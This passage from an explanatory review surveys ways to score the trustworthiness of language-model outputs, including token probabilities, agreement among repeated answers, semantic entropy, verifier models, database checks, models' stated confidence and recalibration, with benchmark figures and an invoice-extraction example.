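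Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested this kind of score on 267 invoice fields, of which GPT-4o got about 27% wrong. The mean log-probability had an AUROC of .705, within the range that Jin and colleagues found for raw confidence signals. Kumar, who works for the software vendor Perfios, then trained classifiers on 1,072 other fields labelled correct or incorrect. A classifier that used several statistics of the token probabilities, such as their minimum and spread, reached an AUROC of .880. Token probabilities therefore contain more information than their average shows, but Kumar needed labelled examples to extract it.

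Another of Kumar's classifiers reached .896 without using token probabilities. It relied instead on signals from the text-recognition software, such as how clearly it had read the characters. Kumar concludes that the document, not the model, causes most extraction errors. The gap between .880 and .896 is weak evidence for that because the test had only about 70 wrong fields, but the result does show that a score can do well without access to the model's internals. Such scores are useful because providers often withhold token probabilities. Goh and Mueller had to leave the token-probability score out of their tests of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro for that reason.

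### Agreement between repeated answers

Software can also run the same question through the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and score an answer by the share of runs that agree with it. This method uses the model's other answers in place of ground truth. If two of five runs give the total as 1530.50 and three give 1530.00, the answer 1530.50 scores .40.

In Kumar's invoice test, agreement over five repeats had an AUROC of .744, only slightly better than the mean log-probability, and took five times as much computation. With five repeats the score can take only a few values, so many correct and incorrect fields get the same score. Kumar got more from using two different prompts. One requests each field by name, which tends to produce a value even if the document has none. The other asks the model to list what it finds in the document, which tends to miss inconspicuous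 fields. Adding the second reading to a classifier that already had the other signals raised its AUROC from .911 to .928. That classifier ranked fields well, but its scores were poor probabilities, with an ECE of .199. Kumar recalibrated them, which lowered the ECE to .034.

Counting matches works for amounts and dates but not for free text, where answers can mean the same thing but share few words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore grouped answers by meaning in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*.

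1. Sample several answers to the same question. The main tests used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model, or a smaller model built for this purpose, makes the comparison.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, which is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more meanings.

In the version for models that hide their token probabilities, $P(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, and

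$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

Suppose five answers about the supplier's city are "Paris", "It's Paris", "France's capital, Paris", "Lyon" and "It's in Lyon". All five strings differ, so their entropy is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, the highest possible for five answers. Grouped by meaning, they split three to two, and their semantic entropy is 0.67. If all five meant Paris, the semantic entropy would be 0, but the entropy of the strings would still be 1.61 as long as the wordings differed. High entropy is a warning, so a trust score based on it has to reverse the scale.

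Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was .790, compared with .691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. A classifier trained on the model's internal features averaged .687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different source than the test questions. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and are now old, so the figures may not hold for current models.

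For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split each passage into factual claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled new answers and measured their semantic entropy. This avoids treating a biography as doubtful just because one version begins with the person's family and another with their job.

The grouping step can fail too. When some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the software put them in separate groups and marked a correct answer as doubtful.

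A cheaper score in *SelfCheck-Eval* compares words instead of meanings. It pools the words of the sampled answers with those of the answer under test, and estimates the probability of each word $t$ as

$$\hat{p}(t) = \frac{\text{count}(t) + 1}{\text{total words} + \text{distinct words}}$$

The full method also adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings. Without that step, testing "Paris" against the five answers above gives 5/17 (.29), and testing "Lyon" gives 4/17 (.24). The method treats unusual words as a sign of error, so a correct answer with unusual wording can also look suspicious.

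All these scores miss errors that the model repeats. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, as when a model sometimes names the right target of a cancer drug and sometimes a similar wrong one. But if the training data contain a common misconception, the model may repeat it in every answer.

Yu, Niu and He (2026), in *Answer-Level Trust Selection for Physical Vision-Language Reasoning*, measured how much this matters for 20 models that estimate quantities such as speed from video. When software accepted the half of the answers whose repeats agreed most, it rejected only 1.3% of the stable but wrong answers. That figure was almost certain to be near zero, because the repeats agreed in these cases.

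Yu and colleagues' alternative score also changes the question, for example by removing the video, or by altering a number in the accompanying text and checking whether the estimate changes accordingly. This score rejected 41% of the stable errors, but it kept only 73% of comparable correct answers, while agreement alone kept 99%. Averaged over all 20 models, the answers it accepted were barely more accurate than those accepted using agreement alone.

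One of its tests is also questionable. Suppose the text states that a car is 4 metres long, and the model's speed estimate doubles when the researchers change this to 8 metres. The score counts this as evidence that the model relied on the text instead of the video. But if the stated length is the only clue to the scale of the video, doubling the estimate is correct.

### A second model as verifier

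A verifier is a language model that receives the original request and the proposed answer, then rates the answer. Given the Brightstone text and a total of 1530.50, it might return 10 out of 100. Its reading of the source stands in for ground truth. Researchers call the basic method "LLM-as-a-judge", and the verifier can be the model that wrote the answer or another one. (A model can also state a confidence as it answers, which the next section covers.)

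Goh and Mueller found that rating each field of a document in a separate call detected errors better than rating every field in a single call, but separate calls are slow and expensive. A company that tried them on financial documents with more than 50 fields hit its provider's usage limits. A verifier asked for only one rating of the whole document regularly overlooked mistakes in some fields.

### CONSTRUCT's five calls

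Goh and Mueller's own method, CONSTRUCT, published in March 2026, makes five calls however many fields there are. Each call has a different prompt.

| Call | What the verifier does | Score for the document | Score for each field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argues that the output might be wrong, then rates it | 0 to 100 | None |
| 2 | Rates every field | Harmonic mean of the field scores | 0 to 100 |
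| 3 | Picks one of five labels for every field, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect" | Harmonic mean of the field scores | 1, .75, .50, .25 or 0 |
| 4 | Lists doubtful fields, then rates the whole output | 0 to 100 | .1 if listed, .9 if not |
| 5 | Weighs the evidence for every field, lists doubtful ones, then rates the whole output | 0 to 10 | .1 if listed, .9 if not |

The software rescales every rating to a scale from 0 to 1. A field's trust score is the plain average of its four scores from calls 2 to 5. The document's trust score is the plain average of five numbers, one from each call. The calls run at the same time and the software ignores any that take too long, so five calls need not take much longer than one. For a low score, the software also returns the explanation from the call that gave the lowest rating.

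CONSTRUCT needs neither labelled examples nor token probabilities. Goh and Mueller tried using the verifier's token probabilities in place of the fixed .1 and .9, but found them too overconfident and noisy. If all the calls return, the fixed values keep each field's score between .05 and .95. The Brightstone example has field scores of .03 and .99, so it probably comes from a run with missing calls or different settings.

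### How one bad field lowers the harmonic mean

A document is wrong if any of its fields is wrong, so a plain average of field scores would be misleading. The harmonic mean of $n$ field scores $S_1, \dots, S_n$ gives much more weight to the low ones:

$$H = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1/S_i}$$

The field scores in the Brightstone example are .99 for the vendor, .03 for the date, .16 for the total and .98 for the currency. Their harmonic mean is

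$$\frac{4}{\frac{1}{.99} + \frac{1}{.03} + \frac{1}{.16} + \frac{1}{.98}} = \frac{4}{1.01 + 33.33 + 6.25 + 1.02} = .096$$

The date contributes 33.33 of the 41.61 in the denominator. The table shows the effect of replacing one or both of the low scores with .99.

| Doubtful fields | Plain mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Date (.03) and total (.16) | .54 | .10 |
| Date only | .75 | .11 |
| Total only | .78 | .43 |
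| None | .99 | .99 |

A single field scored at .03 lowers the document's score to .11. The published trust score for this output is .18, not .10, because CONSTRUCT takes the harmonic mean separately for calls 2 and 3, then averages those two means with the three direct ratings.

The harmonic mean is not the probability that every field is right, which would be the product of the four scores, about .005, if they were independent probabilities. A bad field has less effect as the number of fields grows. With 56 fields, one at .05 and the rest at .95, the harmonic mean is .72. A score of exactly 0, which calls 2 and 3 both allow, would make the formula divide by zero. The natural fix is to set the mean to 0, but then one "Likely Incorrect" would make the mean 0 however many good fields there were.

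### CONSTRUCT's benchmark results

Goh and Mueller work at Cleanlab, a company whose customers in finance and insurance use CONSTRUCT, so they have a commercial interest in the results. They tested CONSTRUCT on outputs from five OpenAI and Google models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier throughout. They found many wrong reference answers in public test sets, so they corrected two of them (financial news and personal information) and created two new sets (insurance claims and data tables).

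A document needs its own score because even when a model gets most fields right, many documents can still contain an error. On the personal-information texts, with 56 possible fields each, GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right but only 46% of documents entirely right.

For whole documents, CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC than the average token log-probability and a single judge, on all four datasets and for all five models. For individual fields, it did better than a judge that rated all fields in one call and one that made a separate call for each field. Reviewers also found the most errors with CONSTRUCT when they checked as many low-scoring outputs as there were errors. Removing any one of the five calls lowered the overall AUROC by 3.2% to 5.7%, and adding more calls improved it by less than 1%.

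The comparison may have favoured CONSTRUCT because its prompts tell the verifier to look for mistakes and be strict. The competing judges received a prompt, adapted from a 2023 paper, that covers helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. They might have performed closer to CONSTRUCT if told to look for mistakes. Goh and Mueller also did not compare CONSTRUCT with a classifier like Kumar's, which is trained on labelled fields, because the companies they surveyed did not want to label data.

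A verifier can also check an output only against the source text it receives. In the Brightstone example, it can compare 1530.50 with the $1,530.00 in the text. But if scanning software had already misread the amount, the verifier would receive the same wrong amount as the first model and might well approve it.

### Comparing a small model with an expert

In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (November 2026), Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues build a trust score for a small model, the student, using answers from a larger model, the expert, in place of ground truth. The software then scores the student's new answers without running the expert again.

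Ermilova and colleagues give the expert and student models the same questions. They count a student's token as correct if the expert wrote the same token at the same position, and any tokens beyond the end of the expert's answer as wrong. Suppose the expert writes "The total is 1530" and the student writes "The invoice total is 1530", with each word and number as one token. Both answers give the same total, but only one of the student's five tokens, "The", counts as correct because the extra word shifts everything after it. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to decide whether a single token is correct.

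For each token that occurs at least 1,000 times, the software then takes the student's internal features from when it generated that token and finds the direction that best separates matches from mismatches. It sets a series of thresholds along that direction, and a theorem bounds the probability that a matching token passes each one. These bounds don't give the probability that a token that passes is a match, let alone the probability that the answer is true.

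The last step combines these numbers with ordinary token probabilities and entropies to give 15 indicators for each answer. A classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong uses the indicators to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. The method therefore needs labelled answers as well as an expert.

Ermilova and colleagues tested it on medical questions, maths problems and programs in BF, a programming language with only eight commands. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers the classifier recognised as right and the share of wrong answers it recognised as wrong, so guessing scores .50.

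| Task and student | Best set of ordinary indicators | Best set including the new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, MedGemma | .707 | .714 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-8B | .726 | .728 |
| Medicine, Qwen3-0.6B | .856 | .860 |
| Medicine, Qwen3.5-0.8B | .697 | .704 |
| Maths, graded against the expert's solution | .636 | .639 |
| Maths, graded step by step | .713 | .715 |
| BF programs | .624 | .830 |

The gains in medicine and maths are tiny. They are also weak evidence that the extra indicators help, because the researchers tried every combination of indicators and reported the best, and searching over 15 indicators gives many more chances of a good result than searching over eight. With fixed sets for MedGemma, the eight ordinary indicators scored .729 and all 15 scored .727.

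The large gain on BF is also doubtful. In another analysis in the paper, the ordinary indicators scored .795 on the same programs and all 15 indicators scored .809. A single ordinary indicator reached .70, so the .624 in the table looks too low. The smaller gain was statistically significant and seems the safer estimate.

BF is the only task in which a computer could check whether an output was correct, by running the program. Of the student's 3,818 correct programs, 1,490 differed from the reference program, so comparing them token by token would have marked parts of them as wrong. In maths, two other language models graded the solutions. One marked 6,453 of the 6,845 solutions correct, and the other marked 3,452.

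Results on new material were mixed too. Ermilova and colleagues trained a simple classifier with all 15 indicators on one batch of maths problems and tested it on the next. It scored between .50 and .52, about the same as guessing. They also replaced one ordinary indicator with a new one and applied the classifiers across tasks and students. The new indicator did better in 25 of 49 cases.

### Checking claims against a database

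Software can check some claims by looking up the answer. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, July 2026) describes software that checks language models' statements about chemicals. It extracts claims such as a molecular formula or the energy released when a compound forms. It first checks that a formula is well formed, then looks up the compound in public databases. A formula has to match exactly, while an energy may differ by up to a set tolerance. The databases and physical law stand in for ground truth.

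The trust score is the share of checked claims that pass:

$$\text{trust score} = \frac{\text{claims that pass}}{\text{claims checked}}$$

If an answer gives a compound's formula, crystal symmetry and formation energy, and only the energy is wrong, it scores .67.

Polat and colleagues tested this share as an estimate of the probability that the model's main claim is right. On 484 items, of which 81% were correct, the share was overconfident, with an ECE of .111. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to outputs with known correctness and uses it to convert scores into probabilities, lowered the ECE to .060 and the Brier score from .121 to .111. A constant score of .81 would have a Brier score of about .154, so even the raw share carried useful information about individual answers. On a larger set of 958 items, the raw share had an ECE of .093, compared with .139 for the models' stated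 confidence.

The share is coarse because most answers contain few checkable claims. With one claim, the score can only be 0 or 1. The formula also ignores any claim that the extractor misses. The extractor found a usable value in 80% of answers about molecular formulas but only 54% of those about crystal symmetry. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its formulas with subscript characters that the extractor could not read, so almost none of its many errors triggered a warning.

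The scored claims may also have little to do with the question. In one set of tasks, the models had to use a chemical fact in a calculation or comparison. Polat and colleagues audited 205 of the warnings and found that 203 were about claims that did not affect the final answer. An answer can therefore score well on its incidental facts and still contain an arithmetic mistake.

Even a database can be the wrong reference. The software at first flagged 116 values for the band gap, an electrical property of materials. Of these, 107 were correct laboratory measurements, but the database held computed values, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. Once the researchers accepted either measured or computed values, no band-gap errors remained.

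They also compared the database checks with a judge and two agreement scores on the same claims. Each cell gives precision (the share of warnings that were justified), followed by recall (the share of errors that triggered a warning).

| Claim | Database checks | Model as judge | Agreement over eight answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | .51 / .92 | .86 / .71 | .40 / .85 | .31 / .93 |
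| Formation energy | .55 / .31 | .53 / .53 | .36 / .67 | .51 / .57 |
| Crystal symmetry | .20 / .69 | .67 / .38 | .17 / .17 | .27 / .20 |

No method was best for every kind of claim. The judge gave few false alarms about formulas but missed more errors than the other methods. Agreement scores caught most wrong formulas, even for rare compounds, because the models tended to give a different wrong formula each time. Models evidently repeated the same error less often here than in Yu and colleagues' video tests, where agreement scores miss such errors.

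The database check was the only method that also supplied a correct value. When Polat and colleagues gave the model that value after each warning, the share of wrong formulas fell from 22% to 4%. An accounts department could check a supplier's name or tax number against its own records in the same way, but it would often have no independent record of the total on a new invoice.

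## How far can a model's own stated confidence be believed?

Another way to score a language model's answer is to ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct. Researchers call the reply stated, or verbalised, confidence. Getting it takes only an extra line in the prompt, and the method works with commercial models whose providers withhold token probabilities. In the best published results, a model's stated confidences were about as good as a human tester's. In other results, they were several times too high or had no useful relation to correctness.

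### Asking for a number

In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask the model to rate its confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 to 100. They tell it that 100 means complete certainty, 50 a coin flip and 25 a random guess among four options. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

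The way a model generates its stated confidence, whether a number or a phrase, does not ensure that it matches the share of correct answers. The choice of scale alone has a large effect. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models and found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies on a scale from 0 to 100. A clerk with a hundred invoices would see many tied scores and could not rank most of the invoices. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better, relative to each model's accuracy.

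A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence in several equivalent ways. The stated confidence varied enough to change which answers passed a threshold. According to *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), such rewording changes the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters more than that of larger ones.

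Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to state their confidence in answers they were given. Stated confidence changed with how a correct answer was written, but barely differed between a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. When the models rated their own answers, stated confidence had an average AUROC of .702. Token probabilities did worse (.568) when computed after the bare question, but better (.757) when computed with the prompt that had produced the answer. Two studies of the same answers could therefore disagree about which kind of confidence is better if they used different prompts to compute token probabilities.

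### Fifteen models and one human tester

*Confidence Bench*, from July 2026, tested 15 models three times each on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are about the movement of objects, and another quarter need precise arithmetic. Others ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on a certain day. One volunteer answered all 200 with internet access and a minute per question.

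The table shows some of the results. The fourth column, calculated from the published figures, is the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .760 | .103 | .182 | .069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | .827 | .103 | .143 | .086 |
| Human tester | .705 | .105 | .208 | .053 |
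| GPT-5 Standard | .766 | .117 | .179 | .067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .694 | .213 | .212 | .198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | .553 | .367 | .247 | .344 |

Flash-Lite scored far worse than the random-guessing baseline of 0.1875. Its stated confidence clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was badly overconfident about moving objects and words in books.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. This can happen because calibration depends on the confidence a model states, and accuracy does not. If Gemini had stated the same confidence for every answer, its accuracy would have given it a Brier score of .143. Its actual confidences lowered that score by .040. Claude Opus 4.6 made more mistakes, but its confidences better separated its mistakes from its correct answers, so they improved its score by .079 over a constant confidence. The human tester's confidences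 gave the largest improvement, .103.

Claude's first place in the ranking is not very secure. Its Brier score differed from Gemini's only after the third decimal place, while scores varied between runs by about .006 for Claude and .012 for Gemini. GPT-5 Standard was slightly ahead of both by ECE.

Within the GPT-5 family, the setting with the least reasoning had the worst Brier score (.141, against .121 for the most). On the unknowable questions, models tended to report 25% confidence but guessed right more often than that, so the better ones were underconfident. The benchmark treats a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. Most refusals came from OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 models that declined to quote copyrighted books, so some scores partly reflect copyright rules. One person wrote all the questions, and the human standard is weak because it also comes from only one person.

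### Eighty-seven open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues tested stated confidence on problems with no known answer. They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that studies curved shapes with differential equations. The model had to be at least 50% confident of proving or disproving each one. It gave each problem a probability of success, then worked on the list for almost three weeks.

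The main analysis leaves out 13 of the problems. Eight had been solved before the model gave its probabilities, two of them by the model itself while it compiled the list. Three did not pose a clear true-or-false question. In the other two, the researchers had left a condition out of their version of the problem, and the model's answer relied on that omission. The results below cover the remaining 87.

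| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| .50–.59 | 42 | .525 | 2 |
| .60–.69 | 19 | .621 | 1 |
| .70–.79 | 17 | .724 | 3 |
| .80–.89 | 8 | .825 | 3 |
| .90–.99 | 1 | .900 | 0 |
| All | 87 | .617 | 9 |

The model's mean stated probability of success was .617, which corresponds to about 54 solutions. It solved nine problems, a success rate of .103, all with computer-checked proofs. Its Brier score was .351, worse than the .25 it would have scored by giving every problem a probability of .50. The expected calibration error (ECE) was .513, which is also the gap between the mean probability and the success rate, because the model was overconfident in every probability band.

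The order of the probabilities was more useful than their size. The AUROC was .714, so a solved problem usually had a higher probability than an unsolved one. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at .75 or above, while 17 problems picked at random would have included fewer than two solved ones on average. The ranking could therefore have helped someone decide where to start, although anyone who planned for 54 theorems would have been badly misled.

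Many of the overestimates occurred because the model treated a promising step as a proof. For example, it gave a probability of .85 to a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities, but could not show that they held.

The study can't show how well the model would have judged problems it considered unpromising, because the model chose the problems and kept only those it rated at .50 or above. Asking it for 100 problems that met this minimum may also have raised its ratings. Excluding some of the 100 problems made little difference to the results; with all of them included, the Brier score was .346 and the AUROC .709.

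Dependence between problems is more serious for the ranking result. The nine solutions came from about six separate arguments, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled whole groups of related problems, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from .407 to .906, which includes the .50 expected from a random ranking. They also do not report how much effort went into each problem. If the model worked harder on the problems it rated highly, its ratings helped produce the results they predicted. None of this could plausibly explain the overconfidence, but the evidence that the model's ratings rank problems usefully is only suggestive and comes from one model.

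### Confidence without a signal

In some tests, stated confidence did not even rank answers usefully. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness. The models had to match the answers to writers aged 17, 28 and 45 and state a confidence for each match. The accuracies and mean confidences below come from the plain version of the task, and the correlations pool four versions.

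| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | .94 | .67 | +.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .76 | .87 | −.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | .63 | .64 | −.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | .35 | .73 | −.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | .25 | .86 | −.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | .23 | .88 | +.015 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's mean confidence almost equalled its accuracy, but its confidence in a particular match did not indicate whether that match was right. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were slightly more confident when wrong than when right, so a reviewer who checked their least confident answers would have found fewer errors than one who checked answers at random.

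Lee chose the texts because their style was misleading, as the 17-year-old had written the most formal one. Each model rated the same three texts many times, so the correlations largely compare three texts, one of which is likely to lead models into confident mistakes. The result shows that a model's stated confidence can be unreliable when superficial cues are misleading, but not how often this happens in ordinary work.

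Questions about financial documents are closer to the clerk's problem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a study from the company Toryx, Sánchez (2026) first asked models to read values from pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reported a mean confidence of 98%, but GPT was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 84.3%. In a harder test, six models searched a folder of relevant and irrelevant documents. On questions that required five linked look-ups, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%, and Sánchez warns that the models' confidence was the same whether they were right or wrong.

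### Newer models

The newest models in *Confidence Bench* are GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Studies from October and November 2026 cover newer models, but on other tasks. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models tried to name the author of a text. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested models on questions about changes in land recorded by satellites, and the figures below are for the questions that required calculation.

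| Task | Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an author | Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Satellite records | Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 94.2% |
| Satellite records | GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 94.9% |
| Satellite records | GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 94.5% |
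| Satellite records | Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 91.8% |

The Claude models were underconfident on both tasks, while GPT-6.1 Sol was overconfident on one and underconfident on the other. On the satellite task, stated confidence separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well for GPT-6 Astra (AUROC .78) and Claude Opus 5.5 (.79), but less well for Gemini 3 Flash (.67).

Other tests still find overconfidence in recent models. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found all eight models overconfident. The best calibrated, Claude Sonnet 5, overstated its accuracy by 10 percentage points, and the worst by almost 60. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 Sol was overconfident by 16 points when it checked text for invented claims. On the satellite calculations, the same model was underconfident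 by about 6 points. The hallucination study concluded that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model, so good calibration on someone else's questions is weak evidence of good calibration on invoices.

Buyers can't get this information from the developers either. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

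### How training raises confidence

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it to follow instructions, using example answers and rewards for preferred or correct ones. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after instruction training, measuring confidence from token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. With instruction training and the usual chat format, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points on average, but expected calibration error (ECE) rose by about 16. ECE went from .057 to .109 for the larger Llama 3.1 model and from .062 to .421 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. The instruction-tuned models were also worse calibrated when asked to state their confidence.

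This comparison does not separate the effect of rewards from that of example answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), which gives more direct evidence, reports that models rewarded for verifiably correct answers become extremely confident even when wrong, and that the changes that most improve an overconfident model's accuracy tend to worsen its calibration. Lee also cites Xie and colleagues, who found that learning from examples tends to produce calibrated confidence, while optimising for rewards produces overconfidence.

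A reward for correctness alone gives a right answer the same credit whether the model's confidence is .55 or .99, so it does not reward caution. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks add to the problem by giving "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise the score.

But rewarding correct answers does not always make calibration worse. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used such a reward to train Qwen3-8B, a small model that writes out its reasoning, on maths problems. On maths tests, accuracy rose from 59% to 64% and the ECE of its stated confidence fell from .344 to .315. On general questions, accuracy fell slightly and ECE rose from .469 to .515. This is most likely because stated confidence stayed high throughout, so calibration mostly followed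 accuracy.

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that their median stated confidence was always between .80 and 1.00. The larger models were better calibrated because they were right more often, not because they stated lower confidence.

### Rewarding honest confidence

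Developers can add a reward for calibration. Damani and colleagues, for example, proposed a reward that combines correctness with the Brier rule. With this reward, the expected calibration error (ECE) of Wang and colleagues' model fell to .145 on maths and .312 on general questions. But the model still used only a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39% lower on one maths test than on an easier one, while its mean confidence was only 10% lower.

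Wang and colleagues trace this to the way the model learns. During training it samples a confidence, receives a reward and adjusts. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that it states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward over all values. The push towards value $i$ is then

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If the right confidence for a hard question is .40 but the model states .40 only once in a thousand times, training pushes the model toward .40 with a thousandth of the difference in reward. Before training, fewer than 5% of the confidences stated by the three reasoning models in the study were below .50, so training had little chance to make low values more common.

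To fix this, they widen the range of the model's stated confidence before training it with rewards. They sample 50 answers to each question and label each answer with the average of the question's success rate and that answer's own correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 are right, the success rate is .60, so right answers are labelled .80 and wrong ones .30. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples at each confidence level. This lowered ECE further, to .086 on maths and .182 on general questions, without reducing average accuracy.

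The effect on ranking, measured by AUROC, is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues say that the calibration reward alone did not improve AUROC during training, but in their test results on maths, AUROC rose from .719 to .824 with that reward alone and to .863 with their extra step.

### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

The chat format also biases stated confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its four possible answers, and asked how confident they were in that answer. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own reply, and in the other as part of the user's message. On average, the models stated confidence 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared to be their own. When they used words such as "high" and "very low" instead of percentages, the difference was 27 points. GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, showed differences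 of 11 and 22 points.

The confidences were also inconsistent. Only one option can be right, so a model's confidences in the four options should add up to 100%. Their average total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when the answers came from the user.

The researchers therefore recommend copying the model's answer into a new user message before asking for its confidence. The change is easy to make and improved calibration on all four sets of questions. But three-quarters of the answers in the main test were wrong, so anything that lowered all the confidence scores would have improved calibration. The study does not report AUROC, so a department would have to check whether the change also helps it find errors.

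### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration uses outputs whose correctness is known to convert stated confidences into better probabilities. In the conjecture study, for example, dividing all 87 probabilities by six would lower their mean to the success rate of .103 and the Brier score from .351 to about .090. This factor could only be chosen after seeing the results. The AUROC would stay the same because the order of the probabilities would not change. Giving every problem a probability of .103 would produce a Brier score of .093, so nearly all of the improvement comes from correcting the average.

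Engineers usually fit a curve, as Polat and colleagues did with Platt scaling. It turns a confidence $c$ into

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are chosen to fit the checked outputs. A simpler method, temperature scaling, sets $b$ to 0 and $a$ to $1/T$ for some positive $T$. The logarithm is positive for any confidence above .50, and dividing it by $T$ keeps it positive, so the result is always above .50 as well. If a model always states more than .50 but is right less than half the time, no temperature can calibrate it.

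Shen found this limit in 8 of 22 combinations of model and task. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly, with an ECE of .687. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to .262, while Platt scaling reduced it to .030.

Despite that .030, the model's confidences hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was .516, and Platt scaling with a positive $a$ cannot improve it because it leaves their order unchanged. The recalibrated confidences correctly reflect that a quarter of the answers are right, but a reviewer still can't use them to tell which ones. More accurate models can have the same problem. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89.2% of the same questions right, with an AUROC of .509.

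The wrong recalibration method can also make confidence scores worse. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression, which fits a series of steps, had an ECE close to Platt scaling's, but it merged an average of 20 confidence levels into about five. With more outputs tied at the same score, a department has fewer possible thresholds. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling cut one small Llama model's ECE from .568 to .008 on one set of questions. On another set, a method that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin worsened the same model's ECE from .176 to .232.

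A correction fitted to one task may not work on another. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections for token-probability scores transferred unevenly between datasets and models. Shen chose confidence thresholds on the science questions to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 20%, then applied them to questions about common misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by between 1 and 31 percentage points. Recalibrating on the new task reduced the excess from 12.6 points to 0.9 for Gemma 3 (12 billion parameters), but left Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) about 30 points over the limit, because its confidence scores were too poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

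Shen used 200 checked questions for each model and task. An accounts department could collect that many from its past invoices, but it would need a new set whenever it changed the model or started processing a different kind of document.

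## When does a high trust score mislead?

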